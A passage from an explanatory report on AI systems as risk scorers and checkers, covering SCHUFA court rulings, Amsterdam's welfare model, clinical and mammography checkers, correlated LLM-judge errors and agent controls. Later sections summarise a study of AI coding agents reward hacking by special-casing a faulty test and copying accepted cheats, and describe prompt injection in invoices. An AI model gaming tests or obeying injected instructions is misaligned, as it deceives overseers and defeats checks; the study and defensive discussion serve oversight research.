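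The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's reliance on the distinction between estimating a risk and accepting it. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. Its effect on borrowers was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

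The judges also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, since SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally would not have the information. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), describes how customers faced the same problem when the bank referred them to SCHUFA and SCHUFA referred them back.

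*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this was the first time the CJEU had interpreted the ban. The title is slightly too strong, because under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the recipient does with it. The same SCHUFA score could be a decision if a bank follows it automatically, but only information if the bank examines each application, so SCHUFA's legal position depends partly on how its customers behave. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, pointed out that the ruling did not settle when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it.

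The resulting duties fall on SCHUFA as a company, and the scoring program still has only the task of producing estimates.

### Formal and real authority

The distinction between formal and real authority, introduced by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in 1997, helps to explain what had happened. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI systems that support management decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore gain real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision.

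OQ's lender had formal authority over her loan. But a loan officer who sees a low score without the reasons for it has little basis for disagreeing with it. If he lends anyway and the borrower defaults, his manager may ask why he ignored the score, whereas nobody finds out if he refuses someone who would have repaid. Following the score is the safer choice for him every time, so the score can end up determining the outcome of nearly every application, even though nobody at the bank decided that it should.

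Park studies recommendations from language models and contrasts them with predictions, which only supply information for a decision. The SCHUFA case suggests that this contrast can disappear in practice. Once everyone in the bank knows the cut-off, a score on the wrong side of it works as a recommendation to refuse.

Explicit recommendations raise another problem because they already reflect a judgement about how bad false alarms are compared with missed cases. Park used 20 choices between two options to test how readily models change their recommendations when circumstances give them a legitimate reason to. The test covered OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, from before and after the training that companies use to make models safe and honest. Llama was much less flexible after this training, and GPT and Claude were at least as rigid as the later Llama. Park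 argues that better prompts cannot fully solve this because the company that trains the model has set the limits.

Although the scenarios were not about credit scores, the result gives a bank a reason to ask a language model for the probability of default rather than whether to lend. The model's answer about whether to lend would partly reflect another company's values. The bank can test a probability for calibration and apply its own cut-off.

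### Getting an explanation

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025 with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought she needed much more, including the mathematical formula and the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned to her for each factor.

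The CJEU took a position between the two. It held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a passage quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection website. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that the company does not have to supply a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret, because a court or regulator has to weigh the interests on both sides.

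German courts then disagreed about when people have this right. The ruling *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025; "Merely producing and passing on a score is not an automated decision") required a case-by-case examination of how the recipient had used the score. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) ordered a company to explain which data affected a woman's score and with what weight.

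Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the disagreement on 21 October 2026. According to Pfitzer, the claimant had received a table of his SCHUFA scores from the previous year. For enquiries from a single bank, the probability that he would meet his commitments ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA gave no reason for the difference. The judges held that calculating a score is itself a decision, but that SCHUFA must explain the score only if someone else relied heavily on it in dealing with the claimant.

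The judges also made that reliance easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company turns the person down soon afterwards, the court presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. SCHUFA could not rebut this merely by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves. That duty is evidence of what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but the judges said it does not show how much weight the score has in practice.

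ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the judges sent the claimant's case and three similar ones back to a court in Dresden, so the outcome for him is still open. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people get an explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. The criticism is fair, since someone who saw earlier how her score was calculated might find an error in time to correct it.

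Pfitzer reports that the right to an explanation also does not cover how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. A borrower may therefore learn which of her data lowered her score without learning whether people with that score default as often as it implies. As task owner, the bank should demand calibration figures from SCHUFA, because it is in a better position to do so than the borrower.

Both the scores and the law have changed since these disputes began. SCHUFA has been introducing a new score since spring 2026. It presents the score as more transparent, but vzbv has received complaints about it. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. According to *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz), the provision provides an exception to the ban on automated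 decisions. Companies still need a separate legal basis for processing the data, even if their scores do not count as decisions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam separated the estimate from the decision more fully when it tried to use AI on welfare applications, but it had trouble with the estimate. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system to pick out applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists who obtained several versions of the model, reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and any previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The system marked applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

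*Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, states that the system only gave advice. One employee checked whether each marked application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision about benefits. Staff also had training and written instructions to stop them from trusting the model too much.

The training data made the cut-off a problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was also partly a matter of opinion.

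Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applications do, and that the two kinds of case otherwise look the same as before. The odds that a case deserves investigation then fall from 1 to 7/93, so the odds implied by every score must be multiplied by 7/93. For a score of 0.56, the odds fall from 56/44, or about 1.27, to about 0.096. A new application with that score therefore has about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, rather than 56%.

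By the cut-off formula, a genuine threshold of 56% would mean that a needless investigation was slightly worse than a missed error, while 9% would mean that a missed error was about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city may therefore have intended one value judgement and applied nearly the opposite. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low in the later pilot and could easily have been raised.

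The bias was harder to fix, partly because there are several ways to measure it. Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

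The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the last, which makes it look unfair to Dutch applicants. An imperfect model cannot give equal results on all of these measures if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgement, and the city was right to make it openly.

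The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city then reweighted the training cases, and the gap nearly disappeared. In 2023 it ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Some of the reversal may have been due to chance, given the number of applications, but the correction clearly did not hold up beyond the data the city had tested it on.

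The sources disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's account, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications in parallel, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model had completely replaced their screening, which would have left the city with no direct way to tell whether the model or the caseworkers did better.

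Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had already called in March 2022 for the project to end. They argued that running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better calibration would not have resolved their objection, which was to the burden the city was willing to impose on applicants.

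### Signs that the evaluator has become the decider

The override rate is the share of cases in which a person departs from the decision implied by the score and the cut-off. A rate near zero is the most obvious sign that the score determines the outcome. The Wiesbaden court in effect found a near-zero override rate for low SCHUFA scores, since banks almost never lent to someone whose score was too low.

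A careful loan officer will also nearly always agree with the score if the estimates are good and most applications are straightforward, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the score is making the decisions. The bank can test this by having its officers decide a random sample of applications before they see the score. Suppose they disagree with it in 15% of these cases, but in only 1% when they see it first. Seeing the score first would then be changing about 14 decisions in every 100. That result would show that the score has real authority, but not whether the score or the officers were right.

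The bank can also plant test applications whose scores are based on an obvious mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. If an officer has the full file and still follows the score, they are not checking it.

Overrides need to be counted separately in each direction. Amsterdam's staff could drop an application that Smart Check had marked, or send an unmarked one for investigation. If they had often done the first but never the second, the total number of overrides would have looked adequate, even though no application the model left unmarked would have been investigated.

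Some signs are visible without statistics. An officer may have to justify every override in writing but never have to justify agreeing with the score. He may have two minutes for each application, or see the score but none of the documents behind it. If nobody at the bank can say who chose the cut-off or which costs it reflects, the company that supplied the system has probably made that judgement for the bank.

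If the bank wants loan officers to make the decisions, it has to give them the file, enough time and permission to disagree with the score. Setting a quota for overrides would be a poor remedy, because officers could meet it by overriding good estimates. If the bank prefers to base decisions on the score alone, it should rewrite the assignment to say so, make sure the law allows it, and give refused borrowers a way to have a person reconsider their application.

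## Giving an AI system the job of checking decisions

An AI system acting as a checker takes a decision that a person or another AI system has already made and compares it with a stated criterion. It then passes the decision, flags it for someone's attention, or holds it until someone has dealt with it. For example, a bank may leave lending decisions to its loan officers but want a checker to review them.

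The criterion limits what the checker is responsible for. Suppose a bank's rule caps repayments at 35% of a borrower's income. If the repayments on a loan come to 30% and the borrower later defaults, the checker still did its job by passing the loan. The loan officer made the decision, and the checker's only task was to find breaches of the rule.

A standard for a checker needs to cover at least the share of wrong decisions it catches and the share of correct decisions it flags by mistake. These correspond to a monitor's sensitivity and false alarm rate. If wrong decisions are rare, most flags may be mistaken, as with sepsis alarms.

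### When to check, and how firmly

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model program called AI Consult to check the decisions of clinical officers, who provide most of Kenya's primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program reads a patient's record as the officer fills it in and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, yellow displays a bell that the officer may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

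The best time to check a decision is usually before it takes effect, which may be earlier than the records suggest. Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or the laboratory. In testing, officers had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it awkward to take them back. The check now runs whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis. Checking afterwards makes more sense if the evidence arrives later, or if delay would do more harm than a reversible mistake. For example, a welfare office might pay an urgent claim at once and check it the following week.

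A check can also be advisory or blocking. Penda's red alert is a mild block, because the officer can acknowledge it and keep the original decision. The invoice system described earlier is stricter, since a held invoice stays unpaid until a clerk decides. Blocking suits decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait. Advice is better if the checker is often wrong or if waiting is dangerous. A task owner who chooses a blocking check must specify what happens when the checker breaks down, because every decision will then either wait or go through unchecked.

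Penda had to adjust its thresholds to keep officers from ignoring the alerts. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, still trigger a red alert, but Penda made the program more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. Even so, 45% of visits initially produced a red alert, falling to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers had learned to avoid the errors in advance. A fall in alerts could also mean that a checker is missing more errors, so a task owner needs a separate test to tell the difference.

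Independent physicians reviewed records from a study of 39,849 patient visits. They found that clinical officers who had an AI program checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. The benefit to patients is less certain. Of the patients whose officers had the program, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which made the language model, ran the study with Penda Health.

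### Every case or a sample, with or without the first answer

Checking every case can stop individual errors, whereas checking a sample mainly shows how common errors are. Penda wanted to stop errors, but officers had to call up an earlier version of its checker themselves, and it covered only about 60% of visits. The current version therefore checks every visit automatically.

Penda's quality team reviewed a random sample of 100 cases from the checker's earlier version and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. This is reassuring, but sampling is better at detecting common problems than at ruling out rare ones. If 3% of the advice were harmful, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 99 cases. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a 3% rate could mean about 30 harmful pieces of advice daily.

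The task owner also has to decide whether the checker sees the first decision. If it does, it can test whether the stated reasons fit the evidence, which usually takes less work than deciding the case again, but a plausible explanation may lead it to the same mistake. A checker that doesn't see the first decision has to reach its own conclusion from the evidence, and someone then has to settle any disagreement. This takes more work, but the first decision cannot influence the checker's conclusion.

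### Why a checker has to make different mistakes

Suppose 400 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and the checker catches 90% of the errors. If someone corrects every error it catches, 40 wrong decisions remain. But if whatever misleads the first decision-maker often misleads the checker too, so that it misses half of the errors, 200 remain.

A checker might miss a loan officer's mistake because both relied on the same outdated salary record or misread the same ambiguous rule. A test that alters correct decisions at random could easily fail to reveal this weakness, since the checker may catch 90% of the planted errors but only half of the officers' real mistakes. The bank should therefore also test the checker on real mistakes. It can find some by asking an experienced officer to redo a sample of loan decisions with better evidence, such as payslips from the employer.

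Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

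In a million further tests, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 tests, a figure that follows from the statistic Knight and Leveson report.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but some students who used this test forgot one of the two angles. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

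Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program and did not make the method useless. Supporters of the method still objected, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The count of joint failures also includes tests on which the programs failed in different ways, which comparing their outputs would have exposed.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used the same specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs from various models in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Even programs in different languages and from different coding systems failed together. Ron and colleagues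 trace many of these joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought the specification did not cause the students' shared faults.

Combining programs still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 tests, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. A check that is not fully independent can therefore be well worth having, but a task owner who assumes full independence will overestimate how much it helps.

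### Language models that agree on the wrong answer

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

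Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this problem. Suppose two models separately judge a set of false claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of the claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The share that both accept is

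*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of the false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 0.5%. At worst, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, so both accept the same 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both accept the same 2.2% or so, more than four times the figure for independent errors.

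That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families, such as those of different companies, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. Within a family it was 0.36. Yet pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted by only a little, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates varied widely and often mattered more than the correlation. A bank that chooses a checker only because another company made it may therefore gain very little. It should compare candidates by how many of its officers' mistakes each one catches.

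Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test that needs no correct answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The test cannot detect a shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a good result does not show that the models are independent.

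Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. In general, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

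When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine judges who were each as accurate as these models, but whose errors were independent, would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the task makes the models look somewhat worse than clear-cut questions would. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat unanimous approval as near certainty.

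### Models that judge their own answers

A model asked to check its own work may also favour it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked that same answer, and all eight showed the bias. Revealing the models' names weakened the bias slightly, so hiding the names is not a remedy.

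Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt that such results show favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they point out that a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. They replaced the model's own wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model and checked whether its preference changed. Only about half of the results from earlier experiments remained statistically significant under this comparison.

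Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge, which rules out the explanation that a model prefers its own answers only because they are better. The model may still approve a wrong answer because it holds the same mistaken belief it had when it wrote it. Whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated mistake matters for explaining the bias, but much less for assigning a checker, because a model that passes its own mistakes is of equally little use in either case.

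### The German safety net

The best evidence about AI checkers outside the laboratory comes from breast screening. In Germany's programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each set of X-rays separately. If either finds something suspicious, they meet with a senior radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when radiologists at 12 sites could use an AI system. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, and at least one radiologist used the system for 260,739 of them.

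The system's "safety net" is a checker in the sense used here. The radiologist first reads the scan without its help. If the radiologist calls the scan normal but the AI system has rated it highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist then has to review the decision and either accept or reject the suggestion.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans that the system rated suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 |
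| Alerts shown after a radiologist had called the scan normal | 2,233 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Accepted alerts that led to a recall | 541 |
| Accepted alerts that led to a cancer diagnosis | 204 |

An alert appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The 204 cancers were about 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed them, though the second radiologist might have caught some.

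The design makes good use of both the radiologist and the system because they assess the scan independently. The alert appears only after the radiologist has formed an opinion, so it cannot shape the first reading, and the decision is still easy to change at that point. It blocks the radiologist only long enough to force a second look, which took time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for scans with a safety-net rating and 16 seconds for scans that the system had tagged as normal.

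Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. In some cases the woman may have had a cancer that appeared later, and in others the radiologist may have spared a healthy woman a recall. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this after two to three years. Without that answer, the study can show how many mistakes the radiologists corrected because of the safety net, but not how many it identified.

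Finding more cancers is also not always beneficial. Of the 204, 61 were abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. A health service that counts every diagnosis as a success for the checker would overlook women who were treated unnecessarily.

PRAIM's overall results are harder to attribute to checking. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. But the system also tagged more than half of all scans as normal before anyone read them, which could influence the reading. The study was also not randomised, and some radiologists chose to use the AI software mainly for scans with that tag. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this habit and got similar results from several other analyses.

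### How independent the second look is

A more labor-intensive arrangement uses the AI system as a third reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) sent every scan with the highest AI risk score to the radiologists' meeting, even if both radiologists had called it normal. Among 15,356 women, this added 10 cancers to the 105 that the radiologists had found, but it also added 861 cases to the meetings and led to 149 more recalls. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) tested a less labor-intensive version, in which a single radiologist reviewed such cases.

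The software missed 13 of the cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type. The software and the radiologists therefore had partly different weaknesses, which makes the extra reading worthwhile. But Lehnen and colleagues could count only the cancers that someone had found, so their figures don't show how many the software and the radiologists both missed.

Longer follow-up can reveal some of them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The system identified 54.1% of all cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. It identified only 25.0% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings.

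Interval cancers matter most for a checker, because screening had passed them. The system found a quarter of them, but would have found about 54% if they had been no harder for it than other cancers. Some of these tumours were probably too small to see at the time of the scan, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a hospital that expected the system to catch half of its radiologists' misses would be disappointed. Finding a quarter is still useful, because those women would otherwise have waited for a diagnosis.

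### Sorting scans in Sweden

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 before anyone had made a decision. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. In the terms used here, it was a risk evaluator whose estimates determined how much checking people did, whereas the German safety net checks what a radiologist has just decided.

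MASAI has the stronger design because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
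| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not be much more common with AI, and it did. It did not show that AI reduces them, despite AusDoc's headline. The 12% difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

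Sorting has a weakness that the safety net avoids. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan instead of two. Lehnen and colleagues used a version of the same software, and nearly all of the 13 cancers it missed had scores that would have sent them to a single reader in Sweden. The trial's results suggest that the benefits outweighed such losses overall, but they apply to the whole arrangement and cannot show how much of the improvement came from the sorting and how much from the help with reading.

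The choice between the two designs should depend on the problem a hospital wants to solve. If it has too few radiologists, it could use the design tested in MASAI, which has randomised evidence that they can safely do less reading. If it can keep two readers and wants to catch what they miss, a safety net is the more direct solution, although the evidence for it is observational.

### What a wrong pass does to later work

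A wrong pass in screening mostly harms one woman, because radiologists rarely treat one scan as a model for the next. But when AI agents share their work, each can see what the check has accepted and could use it as a model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the consequences in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed all the tests the agents could see, and entered the program in a record that teammates could read.

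The check therefore applied its criterion correctly, but the criterion was wrong, so the check rejected honest work and accepted cheating. Agents working alone cheated only 7% of the time. The table shows what happened when they saw a teammate's work first. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
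| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat without a label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a checker, because blocking a bad decision did not stop it from influencing later ones. The AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is excellent by the usual standard. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves.

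Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited acceptance in their written reasoning. A single sentence saying that programs which passed the visible tests would be accepted had a similar effect. Of the 68 agents who received it, 30 cheated without seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 who did not receive it. Agents may also simply learn a method from the record, since only cheats passed. This would explain why they copied rejected cheats as well. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right.

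The effect also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents will copy mistakes in a bank or a hospital. The comparisons between labels are more informative, because Vaid showed agents the identical cheat and changed only its label in the record.

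The timing of a correction matters as much as its content. A warning worked far better before the check had accepted the cheat than afterwards. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which agents cannot write their code to fit, and giving honest agents a way to have an acceptance reversed. The assignment should also specify what happens to rejected work, because leaving it where other agents can read it is risky. A task owner can move it to a separate log that only the reviewers see, although Vaid has not yet tested whether removing it stops agents from copying it.

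## Making the work controlled and transparent

A standard is of little use if the system can act outside its task or if nobody can find out later what it did. Organisations often promise that an AI system's work is "controlled" and "transparent", and both words need testable definitions.

Work is controlled if the system acts only within its permissions, if someone with enough time and knowledge can stop or overrule it, and if its version and scope cannot change unnoticed. Work is transparent if an outsider can reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs, which version and assignment applied, and whom it notified. Work can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a care home's night system might keep a complete record of every alert although nobody on duty knows how to switch it off.

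### Testing for control

The most direct way to test permissions is to have the system attempt something it isn't allowed to do. The invoice system described earlier may hold an invoice but not pay one, so the auditors could tell a test copy to make a payment. The control is sound if the payment fails because the system has no access to the bank account. It is weak if the system declines only because of its instructions, since a differently worded request might change its answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the legal duties of companies that supply AI agents, calls for the stronger control, described as "privilege minimization outside the generative model".

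The invoice system needs such a limit because it reads documents from strangers. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice to make the system approve it, a trick known as prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2" for such risks in February 2026. Under the rule, an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. The invoice system does all three, and its holds affect people by delaying payments to suppliers. The rule therefore supports the finance director's decision to have a clerk review every hold.

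Whether someone can overrule an AI system depends partly on how fast it acts and how quickly she can check its decisions. Suppose a system approves 600 refunds an hour and one employee oversees it. If she needs 30 seconds to check a refund, she can check 120 an hour, leaving 480 unchecked. If the money leaves within two seconds, she cannot stop the refund she is reading. Delaying every payment by an hour would let her cancel the ones she doubts, but the company would still need five employees to check them all. The company can test the arrangement by planting a few wrong refunds and counting how many she reverses in time.

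Stopping a system can also do harm. If a nurse switches off a faulty sepsis monitor, she ends the false alarms but also stops the monitoring of her patients. A test of the off switch should therefore continue until someone has taken over the monitoring.

Changes of version and scope are harder to detect. Nannini and colleagues distinguish an agent's ordinary flexibility, such as choosing among tools that its maker has documented and tested, from changes that nobody assessed. After installation, an agent may keep learning from its work, find new ways to combine its tools, or build up memories that gradually change what it does. A version number would not reveal these changes, because nobody installs a new version. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving a copy of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, and continuously comparing its behaviour with a baseline.

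The comparison has to allow for chance. Suppose the invoice system finds 95% of planted duplicates on average, and the auditors plant 100 new ones each month. It will find 92 or fewer in about one month in eight, so a result of 92 is no reason for alarm. It will find 88 or fewer in less than one month in 200, so after a result that low the finance director should look for a change, which the saved copies can help her find.

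### Testing for transparency

To test transparency, the task owner can give the records of ten past cases to an auditor who had no part in the work. The auditor should be able to establish what the system received and produced, which version and assignment it was working under, and who was told, without asking the staff or the system. The ten should include at least one case in which the system did nothing. If a resident fell and no alert followed, a log that contains only alerts will have no entry for the fall, and the auditor cannot tell whether the sensor failed, the system ignored the reading or the message got lost.

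None of this requires her to understand how the model works. She can establish that the system received a reading at 3:02, sent no alert, and was running with the correct settings, even if no one can explain how the model turns readings into alerts. Even a bank that scores borrowers with a simple formula could fail her test if it kept no copy of the data it used.

Whether such a record is enough depends on which of the three roles the system has. For a monitor it usually is, because the nurse who gets the alarm can examine the patient. A checker must also state the criterion and evidence for each flag, for example that repayments are 38% of income and the limit is 35%. The loan officer can then verify the flag in a minute, however the checker arrived at it.

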